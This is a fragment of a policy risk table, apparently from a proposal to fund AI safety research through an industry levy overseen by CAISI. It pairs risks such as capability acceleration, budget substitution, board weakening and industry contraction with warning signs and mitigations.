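| Research mainly speeds up AI development | Developers use the results to train more powerful models rather than to fix problems | Change how reviewers score proposals and share fewer technical details |
| Congress uses the levy to replace its own spending | CAISI's budget falls soon after the levy begins | Fix the government's contribution in law for several years |
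| Politicians weaken the board | Seats stay empty and decisions are late | Let members stay until someone replaces them |
| The industry shrinks | The rate approaches the 0.2% cap | Use the reserve and award fewer new grants |
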